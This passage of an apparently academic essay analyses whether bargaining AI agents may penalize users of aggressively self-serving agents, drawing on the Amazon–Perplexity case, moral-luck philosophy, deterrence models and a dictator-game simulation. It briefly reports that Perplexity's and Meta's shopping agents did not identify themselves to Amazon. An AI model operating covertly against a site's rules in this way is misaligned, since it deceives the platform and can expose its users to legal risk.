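In public, the two companies described agents differently. Perplexity accused Amazon of denying people the freedom to hire help and likened its agent to "an assistant or an employee", Customer Experience Dive reported. Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery app, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

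On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case the appeals court had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook. Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had collected there, Search Engine Journal reported.

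The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it a week later while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On August 4, a three-judge panel threw out the order.

The panel's reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" as meaning a person and called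 the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left Perplexity and the user, and the judges concluded that the user accesses the store with the Assistant's help.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant's acts should be attributed to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. The judges answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's computers. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

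The judges also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon had said that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10.

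The dispute then moved toward contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied heavily on a technical description of the Assistant, so a finding that the description was wrong could reopen the question of who accesses the store.

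### What follows from attributing access to the user

The ruling gives the case for penalties only limited support. A federal court held that the person, not the company, is the one who acts, but it was interpreting a single word in an anti-hacking law. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not address whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims for harm. They also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing a site.

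The ruling is a poor guide to blame because it depends heavily on the route the data takes. Wilson Sonsini concludes from it that AI companies should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers instead of on the customer's laptop, a court might decide that Perplexity accesses the store. But the customer would have typed the same request, known the same things and received the same goods, so what she deserves would not change.

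Having access through an agent is also different from deciding how the agent behaves once it has access. Perplexity's customers decided to send the Assistant to Amazon, but Perplexity decided that it would not identify itself. If that was wrong, the customers' access does not make them responsible for it. Similarly, Lena sent her agent to Omar, but its developer decided how much of the gain it would try to take from him.

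Users could still face legal claims. A footnote in the opinion preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users' access through terms of service. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible, and whether Amazon could sue them instead. Treating the user as the actor protects the company, but it could shift some of the legal risk to the person least able to bear it.

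When customers sent Muse to Amazon, a popup told them that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Yet many of Amazon's complaints, as Constantin lists them, concern Meta's choices, including that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. The block took away a convenience, but customers could still shop by hand, so it was close to withdrawing a courtesy, the mildest grade of worse treatment. To justify raising these customers' prices to put pressure on Meta, Amazon would have needed a much better reason than their use of Muse.

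### Keeping the $70

The argument from benefit applies even if Lena chose nothing. Suppose she makes ten purchases like the van in a year, all from sellers with restrained agents. She gains $70 on each of the eight purchases where the seller's agent has no clause, and $25 on each of the two where the agent penalizes her. Her total is $610, compared with the $500 a restrained agent would have earned her. It is hard to sympathize much with a complaint about the two penalties when she accepts the $560 from the other purchases without objection.

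With these figures, she comes out ahead as long as fewer than about 44 percent of the sellers penalize her. In that range, she is asking to keep a code that leaves her better off overall without bearing its costs.

Several philosophers have examined what people owe when they gain from wrongs they did not commit. Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), argues that innocent beneficiaries can have duties to the victims, because people who sincerely condemn an injustice should not be content to keep its proceeds. Christian Barry and Robert Goodin, in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), ask what beneficiaries owe if they neither helped nor colluded in the wrong, including when they cannot simply hand the benefit back. Pasternak, in *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014), argues that people who willingly accept such benefits can owe more than those who receive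 them unasked.

This argument covers people whom the authorization argument does not. Emma did not choose her agent, but her employer lets her keep what she does not spend, and the extra money is in her account. On Butt's view, she might owe a seller the $20 she gained at his expense. Carla, who sought that kind of gain, might owe him the full $30 he lost.

One objection is that there may be no wrong to benefit from, since driving a hard bargain over a used van is legal and ordinary, while much of this literature is about grave injustices such as the seizure of land or colonial exploitation. But an agent following a partial code, by definition, takes more than impartially justified rules would allow, so Lena has something to give back. Her duty is surely weaker, though, than if she had inherited a stolen farm.

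A more damaging objection is that the penalty gives nothing to the eight sellers who lost out, and they are the ones with a claim on Lena's gains. The two sellers whose agents penalize her have no such claim, and compared with matching, the penalty only destroys another $15. Similarly, someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has to return it to the owner, but that doesn't entitle the neighbors to damage it.

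Defenders could answer that Lena is in no position to complain about a code she benefits from, and that they never meant the penalty as repayment. This argument has some merit, and agency law has a similar idea. A principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of a deal her agent had no authority to make cannot reject the parts she dislikes. But the rule requires her to know the important facts, and it covers one transaction at a time, so accepting a favorable deal in March does not commit her to a bad one in June. The rule is also a reason to deny her relief, and having a weak complaint about a loss does not mean she deserved it.

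Omar's agent would also rarely have information about whether Lena is ahead. She might have installed her agent that morning and gained nothing from it yet, and a clause based only on her agent's code would still penalize her. The benefit argument justifies asking people to return identifiable gains to the people who lost them, but it doesn't support a penalty that destroys money.

### Whether customers are members

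The remaining argument treats the developer as a group and Lena as part of it. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that members may bear a collective's punishment in their role as members. That condition limits the argument considerably. When a football league docks a club points because its owner broke the financial rules, players who did nothing wrong may lose a title, but they lose it as players of that club. The league could not fairly also fine each of them for the owner's conduct.

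Lena is probably not a member of any organization here. Members usually have some part in an organization's work or decisions. The developer's engineers train the model, its executives approve the code, and its shareholders can vote. Lena pays a subscription, owes the company nothing else and can leave next month. The argument would be stronger if she belonged to a cooperative whose users voted on how their agents bargain, particularly if she had voted for the partial code.

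Even then, the penalty would have to affect her as a user of the agent. Losing access to a website through that agent, as Muse's users did, arguably meets this condition. Losing $10 on a van is harder to count as such a penalty, because the money was hers as a buyer and did not come with membership.

If customers are not members, they might still be complicit. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* (2018), Lawford-Smith argues that to show shoppers are complicit in the mistreatment of factory workers, one has to show that they are not something worse, such as the main wrongdoers, and that they meet the conditions of a plausible theory of complicity. She compares two theories. Christopher Kutz's focuses on people's intention to take part in something together, which is hard to apply to shoppers who have never met. She finds Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's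 theory more suitable. They hold that complicity comes in degrees and depends mainly on whether someone knowingly contributes to another's wrong.

On this second theory, Carla is a good candidate for being held responsible, because she knows how her agent bargains and her subscription helps pay for it. Dev pays too, through the price of his phone, but he would be responsible only if he ought to have known what he was paying for. Emma's employer pays for her agent, so she contributes almost nothing.

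Lawford-Smith's other condition matters more for agents than for clothes. Carla sends her agent to a particular seller, expecting it to squeeze him, whereas someone who buys a shirt doesn't send anyone to the factory. "Complicit" may be too mild a word for Carla, because if squeezing the seller is wrong, she is one of the people doing it.

The standard objection to consumer complicity is that a single purchase makes no difference. A developer with a million subscribers will not rewrite its code because Carla cancels. That seems a reason to assign her only a small share of the blame, but not to clear her of it, since her payments and everyone else's keep the code on the market. The objection also does not apply to what she does to the seller, because her decision determines that.

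Complicity is a kind of fault, so unlike the argument from benefit, it could show that a person deserves worse treatment. But it could show this only for people who knowingly contribute to what their agents do, and only in proportion to how much they contribute. A clause that responds to the agent's code can't make those distinctions, so it would charge Emma the same $10 as Carla.

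## The case from moral luck

Emma's best defense is that she had no say in how her agent bargains. Defenders of penalties can answer that people often bear consequences they could not control. If two drivers recklessly run a red light and one of them hits a pedestrian, the law treats that driver far more harshly, though neither could control whether someone was crossing. If luck can affect a driver's punishment that much, Emma's bad luck with her agent may not excuse her.

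Philosophers call this moral luck. The phrase comes from Bernard Williams, who used it as the title of a 1976 paper. Thomas Nagel wrote a reply, and in its revised version, *Moral Luck* (1979), he defines moral luck as cases where a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control, yet other people still judge him for it. Most people also agree with Immanuel Kant that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. Nagel argues that this principle conflicts with how people actually judge each other. Chance affects so much of what people do that applying the principle consistently would leave almost nothing to judge.

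### Which kind of luck Emma has

Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives their usual names. Resultant luck affects how an action turns out, as with the pedestrian. Circumstantial luck affects which situations a person faces, and constitutive luck affects her character and abilities. Causal luck lies in the earlier events that lead to her choices.

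A person whose developer happened to write a partial code has bad circumstantial luck. Nagel's main example is the ordinary citizens of Nazi Germany, who faced a test of courage that most of them failed. People in other countries might have failed it too, but they are not culpable in the same way because they never faced it. Dev's case is similar, though trivial by comparison. His phone came with a partial agent, so he had to decide whether to look into it and replace it, while the owner of a different phone did not. If Dev finds out how his agent bargains and keeps it anyway, others can judge him for that, even if the other owner would have done the same.

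The argument fits Emma much less well. Circumstances may determine which choices a person faces, but the person still has to choose wrongly, and Emma had no choice to make. Nagel says that people answer for what fate contributes "provided they have made some contribution to begin with". In cases of negligence, he suggests, culpability is roughly the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. A truck driver who skipped a brake check is to blame if he cannot stop in time and kills a child. A driver who did everything right will feel terrible about the death but has nothing to reproach himself for. Emma is not at fault, so by this formula she has no culpability, however much Omar loses because of her agent.

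Nagel comes closer to Emma's situation in a footnote about Americans who opposed the Vietnam War from the start. Many felt compromised by their country's crimes, although he thinks they were not responsible for them. Emma might be similarly embarrassed by her agent, but that would not make her a fair target for a penalty.

Resultant luck doesn't help the defenders either. Carla is at fault because she picked her agent for its ruthlessness, so it matters how much harm the agent does. Compared with a restrained sale, her agent costs a seller with no clause $30, but costs a seller whose agent penalizes Carla only $20. If outcomes should affect how harshly people treat Carla, they should treat her most harshly after the sales in which no agent penalized her.

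Defenders can use Nagel to attack the premise that lack of control always excuses. That premise would excuse Carla too, since she did not choose the temperament that makes a ruthless agent attractive to her. This is a fair point, but Nagel does not conclude that control is irrelevant. He thinks the problem may have no solution. He also considers judging people for what they did, whatever made them do it, and notes that even this approach allows the ordinary excuses of coercion and ignorance, which are roughly the excuses that Emma and Dev have.

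### The truck driver's regret

Williams, who was less interested in blame, imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something no spectator can, not even a passenger beside him, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily.

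Williams did not say that anyone may blame the driver or make him suffer. Similarly, Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, asks mainly how a person should conduct herself given her connection to an outcome, rather than how others should treat her because of it. The responsibility he defends is not necessarily a basis for punishment. A defense of penalties therefore needs a further argument that luck can justify what other people do to someone. Tony Honoré and David Enoch offer the most promising basis for that argument.

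### Honoré on taking the rough with the smooth

The legal philosopher Honoré argued in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988) that people can be responsible for the results of their actions without being at fault. He called this outcome responsibility. For example, someone who trips a stranger by accident should apologize and help him up. Honoré restated the view in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998), where he explains that people cannot claim responsibility when things go well and disclaim it when they go badly. *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin 2018) quotes three conditions from Honoré's later work that a system of outcome responsibility has to meet, which appear in step 3 below. The argument applies to Lena as follows.

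1. People act without knowing how things will turn out, so every action is in effect a bet.
2. Someone who controls a situation and stands to gain from it may keep the gains but must accept the corresponding risk of loss.
3. A system that works this way is fair if it is impartial, reciprocal and, over a period, beneficial.
4. Lena sends her agent into deals and keeps what it wins.
5. Over a year, she gains more from sellers without a clause than she loses to sellers whose agents penalize her.
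6. So Lena can fairly bear the penalties, even if she has done nothing wrong.

Step 5 is a claim about numbers, so we can check it. In the earlier example of ten purchases and two penalties, Lena finished $110 ahead of the $500 that a restrained agent would have earned her. But the result is sensitive to the agent's quality and price, and to how common penalties are.

| Buyer's agent | Sellers who penalize | Ten purchases earn | Compared with $500 |
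|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partial agent | 2 in 10 | $610 | $110 ahead |
| Strong partial agent, costing $150 a year more | 2 in 10 | $460 after the extra cost | $40 behind |
| Weak partial agent | 2 in 10 | $490 | $10 behind |
| Strong partial agent | 5 in 10 | $475 | $25 behind |

The weak agent in the table runs a partial code but haggles badly, so it gets only $55 from a seller without a clause. A clause that responds to the code still costs the agent's user the full $25. She loses on balance if more than about 17 percent of sellers penalize her, while the threshold for someone with a strong agent is 44 percent. If cheap phones come with weak agents, the people who fail Honoré's test will mostly be those who can least afford the loss.

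Some people can also lose even when the average person gains. Suppose each seller has a 20 percent chance of penalizing Lena. Over ten purchases, she has only about a 3 percent chance of finishing behind. Over two purchases, she has a 36 percent chance of at least one penalty, and a single penalty leaves her with $95 instead of $100. The assumption that people win "over a period" is therefore much safer for those who bargain often.

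Honoré anticipated the complaint that responsibility benefits only those who earn more credit than discredit. He replied that people cannot be sure in advance which group they will be in, that even net losers gain protection because other people are responsible too, and that nearly everyone wants to count as the author of their own actions. These replies are less convincing when people are held responsible for their agents' actions instead of their own. A developer with records of a million deals could predict fairly well which customers will lose. Omar's penalty on Lena compensates nobody, so it protects other people only if it changes how companies write their codes. Someone may also want credit for her own decisions without wanting it for an app's haggling. In any case, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose criticism Zellentin discusses, doubts that an individual's wish to count as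 fully competent could justify a general practice of holding people responsible.

Step 2 also covers only people who control the situation. Zellentin describes how the philosopher David Miller handles the case of an unusually clumsy person who breaks a vase in a glass shop. She could not help knocking it over, but she knew she was clumsy and chose to go in. Carla similarly chose a ruthless agent, but Emma is like a clumsy person whose employer sent her into the shop. Zellentin also argues that if a liability rule is fair because it benefits everyone, it has to be in place before people act. If Dev bought his phone before any seller used a clause, he never accepted that bargain.

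Honoré's principle also entitles people to their gains, which raises a deeper difficulty. If Lena is entitled to the $70 she gets from sellers without a clause, it is hard to see why her agent's code warrants a penalty. If she is not entitled to it, she has no legitimate winnings to set against her losses, and the argument becomes the earlier one about benefiting from wrongdoing.

The test also conflicts with the purpose of a penalty, which is to deter buyers from using partial agents. On these figures, a strong partial agent becomes a bad choice only when more than 44 percent of sellers impose penalties. Above that level its users no longer win on balance, so the penalties fail Honoré's test. Below it, penalties can narrow the agent's advantage, but buyers would still do better to keep it.

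Honoré thought outcome responsibility might require only an apology, and he did not offer his view as a defense of punishment. He thought blame and sanctions need something more, including the capacity to make a rational decision, and should be lighter where circumstances distort a person's freedom to choose. That would reduce any penalty on Emma, probably to nothing.

### Enoch on taking responsibility

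Enoch's argument does not require Emma to control anything or to come out ahead overall. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (Enoch 2011) distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions whether they accept it or not. Other things are too remote for anyone to take responsibility for, and Enoch gives the example of Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves. Penumbral agency, his term for what lies in between, may include the acts of a person's country or young children and the consequences of her own acts that she did not control. A defense of penalties could build on this.

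1. A person is not responsible for what lies in the penumbra of her agency, but she can become responsible by taking responsibility for it.
2. Sometimes she has a moral duty to do so.
3. Emma's agent buys the van for her and the money it saves goes to her, so its conduct lies in her penumbra.
4. When the agent takes $70 and leaves Omar with $20, she has a duty to take responsibility for that.
5. If someone ought to take responsibility, others may treat her as though she had.
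6. So Omar's agent may penalize Emma.

This has an advantage over an argument from blame, because defenders could accept that Emma is blameless and still say that she owes Omar something. Enoch thinks that duties to take responsibility depend on circumstances in the same ordinary way as other duties, so his view is compatible with denying moral luck altogether. Other accounts would not apply to Emma as easily. According to Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, Susan Wolf and Joseph Raz, who also developed Williams's ideas, discuss only what a person has done inadvertently, and Emma did not haggle with Omar, even inadvertently.

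Step 3 is plausible but not certain. Emma has less influence over her agent's code than a parent has over a small child, but Enoch's account also covers the acts of a country whose citizens have very little power over it. It would also be odd if Emma learned that her agent had squeezed Omar and felt no more concerned than a stranger would.

Step 5 is the weak step, and it isn't part of Enoch's account. On his account, Emma becomes responsible only by taking responsibility, so until she does, she has only an unmet duty to take it. Similarly, if someone ought to have promised to help a friend move but didn't, the friend can't hold her to a promise. Emma may not have had time to meet her duty, because Omar's agent can stall the sale before she knows anything is wrong.

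Even if Omar could hold Emma to her duty, he would have to say what it requires. *Moral Entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes three meanings of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Emma could write to Omar and send him the extra $20 without accepting any fault. That would cost her more than a penalty does, but the money would go to the person her agent had treated badly.

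Williams suggested a test for what concerns someone like the truck driver. If the driver would stop worrying once he learned that insurance had paid the family, he was mainly concerned that they not bear the cost. If he would still feel he had to do something himself, he feels agent-regret. Neither concern gives Emma a reason to want her own deal to go badly.

### Adding luck on purpose

Both arguments start from the fact that luck is everywhere, but that doesn't justify creating more of it. In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, Keating (2006) retells the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's story of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for life and sues him for $5 million. Keating separates luck's effect on how much blame Fate deserves from its effect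 on how much he has to pay. Institutions can do a good deal to reduce the effect on payment, for example by charging the costs of accidents to the whole activity that regularly produces them instead of to the individual who happened to cause one.

A penalizing clause does the reverse. Bad luck has already given Emma a partial agent, and whether she also loses $10 depends on which seller she happens to meet. This second piece of luck, unlike the traffic accident, comes from a clause that somebody designed and could leave out. Tadros (2020) argues in *Distributing Responsibility* that social structures affect who ends up responsible for what, and that the resulting distribution can be fair or unfair. A developer who writes a clause knowing that it will burden people who could not choose their agents can't justify it by citing their bad luck.

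Defenders can reply that some people would also lose arbitrarily without clauses, since Omar did not choose to meet a partial agent either. That is a good reason to let his agent match the other agent, but not to let it impose a penalty that also costs him money.

Moral luck does weaken some complaints. If clauses were public when Carla chose her agent, and she still comes out ahead, she cannot object to a penalty merely because she happened to meet a seller with a clause. Emma may owe Omar an apology or repair, but nothing in Nagel, Williams, Honoré or Enoch gives Omar's agent a reason to make her worse off than matching would.

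## The case from deterrence

Penalizing Emma might still be worthwhile if it led companies to stop writing partial codes. This argument doesn't depend on whether she is guilty or benefits overall over a year, but it requires four things to happen in order.

1. Reciprocity clauses lower what a partial code earns for the people who use it.
2. Those people notice that they are doing worse.
3. They complain to the company or leave it.
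4. The company concludes that a restrained code would pay better, and adopts one.

If any of these steps fails, people like Emma lose money for nothing.

### How many clauses it takes

Suppose a share *a* of restrained agents carry a matching clause. A partial agent gets its principal $70 from a restrained agent without the clause and $35 from one with it, so on average she gets 70 − 35*a*. A restrained agent would get her $50 from either. She does worse with the partial agent when 70 − 35*a* is below 50, or once *a* exceeds 4/7, about 57 percent. With penalties her average is 70 − 45*a*, and the threshold is 4/9, the 44 percent mentioned earlier.

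The calculation follows the standard economic model of crime, which Dillbary and Miceli trace to Gary Becker. In that model, people offend if the benefit exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the sanction. Here the benefit is the extra $20, the probability is *a*, and the sanction is $35 or $45. Partial codes that haggle badly have less to gain, so clauses would drive them out first. The weak partial agent described earlier, which gets only $55 from a seller without a clause, loses its advantage once 25 percent of restrained agents match.

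These figures cover only deals with restrained agents. In a deal with a partial agent, another partial agent gets $35, as does a restrained agent that matches, while a restrained agent with no clause gets $20. So a company should add a matching clause when it gives up its partial code. The 57 percent threshold then holds however many partial agents remain. Without the clause, restraint is much harder to justify to the company's customers, who would only break even if half of all agents were partial and every other restrained agent matched.

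I think it is more likely that 57 percent of restrained agents would match than that 44 percent would penalize, even though penalties seem more efficient because fewer agents have to impose them. Penalizing hurts the agent's own principal more than matching does and mostly benefits other people, so each company would rather leave it to its competitors.

Misclassification raises the threshold, because some partial agents escape and some restrained agents suffer by mistake. Suppose agents misread 12 percent of codes in each direction, the error rate of the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test. A partial agent then expects 70 − 30.8a. A restrained agent with no clause of its own gets only $20 when another agent misreads it, so it expects 50 − 3.6a, and the threshold for matching rises to about 74 percent. Criminal law has the same problem. Dillbary and Miceli report that A. Mitchell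 Polinsky and Steven Shavell concluded that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence, as wrongful acquittals do. A harsher sanction can make up for the errors, but it also does more harm to each person punished by mistake.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

Lena's loss puts no pressure on the company unless she realizes that another agent would have done better, and she has little evidence of that. As far as she can tell, her agent found a van for less than she was willing to pay.

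Suppose users notice every deal in which a partial code earns them an extra $20, because the company advertises those deals. But they notice only a share *n* of the deals in which the code leaves them worse off than a restrained agent would, and mistake the rest for ordinary deals. If the code uses matching, users get $15 less in those deals than the $50 a restrained agent would get them. The code's apparent advantage per deal is then 20(1 − a) − 15na, which disappears only when *a* reaches 20/(20 + 15n). If the code uses penalties, the shortfall is $25, so 25 replaces 15 in both expressions.

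| Share of bad deals users notice | Share of restrained agents that must match | Share that must penalize |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 44% |
| Half | 73% | 62% |
| One in five | 87% | 80% |

On these figures, whether users notice bad deals affects deterrence more than how harsh the clause is. If they notice half their bad deals, making sure they notice all of them lowers the threshold for matching from 73 to 57 percent, while switching to penalties lowers it only to 62 percent. Telling Lena why she got $35 would do more to deter her agent's developer than taking another $10 from her.

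In Emma's case, hardly any of the loss reaches the developer. Her employer chose the agent, but she keeps what she doesn't spend, so she pays the penalty and her employer has no reason to switch. Carla, who reads reviews, would probably notice and switch. Penalties are therefore less effective when they fall on Emma, even though she has the stronger claim to be spared them.

Leaving is also a more reliable form of pressure than complaining, because someone who leaves escapes the loss herself, while someone who campaigns for a better code does all the work and shares the benefit with every other user. A company that does feel the pressure could respond more cheaply than by restraining its agents. It could refund the worst losses, or publish a gentler code and keep training its agents to bargain hard. If clauses are based on the published code, companies have a reason to improve only that document.

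### Levinson on who is well placed to act

In "Collective Sanctions" (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson gave an influential reason for putting pressure on people who did nothing wrong. He argued that an authority might punish a group's members without holding them responsible, because they are well placed to "identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" and the threat gives them a reason to do so. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that Athenians also saw such sanctions mainly as a practical tool. Liptak, in *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?*, quotes Levinson's doubt that those who bear the burden are "truly innocent". Liptak explains that defenders of these sanctions often see little difference between committing a crime and failing to stop or report it.

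Group lending is the strongest example for this argument. Dillbary and Miceli describe how the Grameen Bank lets villagers form small groups and guarantee each other's loans. Neighbors can tell who is likely to repay when the bank can't, and they can put pressure on someone who falls behind.

An agent's users have few of these advantages. Nobody needs their help to identify the culprit, because everyone knows which company wrote the code. They are also poorly placed to monitor the company, since Omar's agent may understand that code better than Lena does. And one subscriber among a million has almost no control over the company. Levinson also held that a sanction on one random member has the same effect as one spread across the group, provided the group has enough solidarity. Users of the same app are mostly strangers, so a $10 sanction on Lena does not trouble Dev.

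Levinson's reasoning justifies burdening members by the influence they have. It therefore gives some support to burdening people who can easily leave, but almost none to burdening Emma, who has no influence.

A closer parallel to a developer is someone who organizes wrongdoing by others. Inspired by Russia's state-sponsored doping, Leshem and Wickelgren (2023), in *Deterrence of Orchestrated Cheating*, modeled sanctions on a whole group after the authorities catch enough of its members cheating. They found that such sanctions can deter a leader who would otherwise help the members avoid detection. Unlike Emma, though, the athletes who trigger the sanction have themselves cheated.

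Experiments on ordinary groups are less encouraging. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) describes a test with 108 Columbia University students. In groups of three, each student received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and chose how many to put into a common project. A computer had a one-in-three chance of checking each group. If someone had put in 10 tokens or fewer, it fined either that person or the whole group, depending on the condition. Group fines did not raise contributions overall. When students could also punish each other, which is the means by which collective sanctions are supposed to work, contributions were lower with group fines than with individual ones. Group fines were associated with higher contributions from men and lower contributions from women. Most participants considered group fines unfair, and those who did tended to contribute less.

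If pressure fails among three people playing together for 15 rounds, it is unlikely to work better among a million strangers. However, participants in the experiment could not leave the group, and leaving is the main option an agent's users have. A company might also turn the pressure to its advantage. *Are Collective Punishment Policies Doomed to Backfire?* (2025) argues that punishing a whole group tends to strengthen its members' shared identity. Few people identify with their shopping agent, but a company could tell its customers that rivals are ganging up on them.

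### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

Simulations give deterrence more support. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament between nine strategies, each a short text that every player can read. The design is based on program equilibrium, with prose instead of computer code. In each round, one strategy acts as the dictator and either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each strategy plays both roles against all nine, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

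A player who receives *v* units scores ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives each player ln 31, about 3.43. Taking gives the dictator ln 61, about 4.11, and the recipient nothing. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about 5.07 times as much. A strategy that shares with five more players gains overall if that persuades one more player to share with it.

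| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Score | Toward Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 | Shares |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they also share with the selfish | 59.0 | Takes |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 | Shares |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who cooperate only with cooperators | 56.3 | Takes |
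| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems kind or cooperative | 55.6 | Shares |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 | Shares |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose choice depends on the recipient in a complex way | 52.9 | Takes |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 | Shares |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 | Takes |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Two newer models given the same pairs matched the original on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

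Glass also asked which strategy people should submit if they care only about total welfare and all make the same choice. Generous ranked eighth of nine, because self-interested players respond with strategies that exploit it. Cooperation coalition ranked first, narrowly ahead of Chivalry and Mirror. This illustrates the deterrence argument, since conditional kindness produced more welfare than unconditional kindness.

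The treatment of Generous is harder to accept. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, which shares unconditionally, because unconditional sharing helps selfish players survive. An agent with a reciprocity clause based on the same model would bargain hard with Omar if his agent had no clause, even though his agent is considerate to everyone. Anyone who accepts penalties on innocent people for the sake of deterrence needs a reason to reject this one.

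In Glass's simulated populations, where successful strategies spread, about 80 percent of random starting mixes ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each making up a third of the population, while Generous nearly disappeared. In the other 20 percent, Chivalry took from the strategies that exploited Generous, and Generous survived. Total welfare differed by only 0.3 percent between the two outcomes, so harshness toward unconditionally kind agents achieved almost nothing. The gentler outcome was fragile, though, and disappeared when about 11 percent of the people submitting strategies cared only about total welfare.

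The van sale is less favorable to cooperation than this game. If Omar's agent shows restraint toward another restrained agent, it costs him $20 and gives the other side $30, an exchange rate of 1.5. Glass found that cooperation prevails at any rate above 1, but that the outcome that protects Generous needs a rate above 4. Glass also acknowledges that the game is simpler than commerce, because players meet once, choose between two actions and can read each other's rules with certainty. The most important difference from a reciprocity clause is that whoever submits a strategy to the game receives its score, whereas a developer that brings a bad strategy to market passes the poor results on to its customers.

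### Whether a rule consequentialist should adopt the clause

Under the rule consequentialism described earlier, the merit of a code depends on what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it. Suppose agents meet at random and every agent outside the code is partial. Two restrained agents produce $100 a sale, and two partial agents produce $70. A mixed pair produces $90 if the restrained agent has no clause, $70 if it matches and $55 if it penalizes.

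| Code | Average gain per sale at 90% acceptance | Average across all acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint with no clause | $97.90 | $86.67 |
| Restraint with matching | $94.30 | $80.00 |
| Restraint with penalties | $91.60 | $75.00 |

The two columns correspond to two versions of the theory. The 90 percent figure is Brad Hooker's. Hooker and Fletcher defend it in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2008) as close enough to 100 that the rules are still meant for the whole of society. Michael Ridge objects that any single figure is arbitrary, and ranks codes by their average value across all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply that one extreme value can distort an average. For example, a code worth 100 at every level would rank below one worth −10 at low and middle levels and 323 at full acceptance.

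Unconditional restraint does better in both columns because a clause adds waste to every mixed deal. Hooker gives some priority to the worst off, which favors matching because it raises Omar's share from $20 to $35. But matching costs Lena $35, so Omar's dollars would have to count more than twice as much as hers to justify it. A rule consequentialist therefore has little reason to want the clause unless it changes how companies behave.

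A reciprocity clause may well deter partial agents. At 90 percent acceptance with no clause, a partial agent earns $66.50 a sale on average and a restrained one earns $47, so acceptance would probably fall. With matching, the partial agent earns $35 and the restrained one $48.50. Evaluating codes at a fixed acceptance rate hides this advantage, except for any effect the clause has on the remaining 10 percent. For matching to beat unconditional restraint in the first column, the threat would have to make about 64 percent of those holdouts act with restraint. For penalties, the figure is about 76 percent.

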